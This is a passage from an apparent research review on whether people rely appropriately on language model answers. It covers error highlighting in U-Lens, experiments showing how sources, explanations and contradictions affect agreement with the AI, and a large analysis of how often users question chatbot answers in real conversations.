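Both versions used the same software to estimate the support for individual sentences and details, so this experiment is better evidence about the display than the code study is. However, U-Lens also marked parts of sentences and used a language model to look for conflicting claims, so the experiment did not test the display alone. The researchers also avoided answers that were nearly free of errors. In a more accurate answer, many of the highest-ranked passages would be correct, so U-Lens would probably lead users to make more unnecessary checks.

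Some participants worried about errors that U-Lens had not marked. One said "there is no way I would verify that sentence" if it had no mark. Others felt they understood the answer less well because they had read it in fragments. The study counted how many checks were on real errors, but this count doesn't show how many errors people missed in the rest of the text. People may assume that unmarked text is safe, just as they may assume that a model is safe to rely on outside its described weak spots.

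### Sources and contradictions

People can also look for signs of error in the answer itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine. Participants who avoided a wrong answer had often opened a source or noticed a contradiction. In one case, ChatGPT answered that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that both cities had hosted them twice.

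The researchers then tested these features with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

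Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, as in many earlier studies. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Sources can help because they give people evidence from outside the model. In the screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, nobody could read the sources, so the icons could work only as a sign of credibility.

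People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. This evidence is weaker, because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The researchers had not added the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Contradictions are useful warnings when they appear, but a model that wrote more consistent explanations for its wrong answers would give readers fewer of them.

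### How people question answers in real conversations

Experiments often encourage people to check a chatbot's answers, because participants are given links and search boxes and know that researchers are studying their responses. To see what people do outside experiments, Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, and the user's reply to each, from conversations between 2023 and 2025. About three quarters of the replies followed a claim or recommendation that the user could have questioned. In 28.7% of those replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

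Few answers included links that might help people check them. Of the answers that users could have questioned, 31.9% contained phrases suggesting outside support, such as mentions of research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The first figure is probably too high, because about a third of the phrases were false alarms in a small manual check. Correcting for this would lower it to about 21%, still roughly 16 times the share with a web address. Some links may also be missing from the saved conversations. Even so, a reader who sees "according to experts" often has no link to open, so she can't check the claim as participants did in the experiment with sources.

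Users behaved only slightly differently after answers that expressed uncertainty. The ratio of users asking for support to users carrying on was about 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of users disputing the answer to users carrying on was about 4% higher. These figures adjust for the topic, the model and the length of the answer, but the uncertain wording may not have caused the differences. A difficult question could both lead a model to hedge and give the user a reason to ask for support.

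The records don't show whether people opened links or searched elsewhere, which were the most common ways of checking in the survey by Warren and colleagues. A language model sorted the replies into categories. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's labels for requests for support and disputes, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most questioning tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies, more than 70% of those replies contained requests or disputes. This group included 14% of the conversations that began with a technical problem, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. This may be partly because users who run faulty code get an error message, while a false sentence in an essay can go unnoticed.
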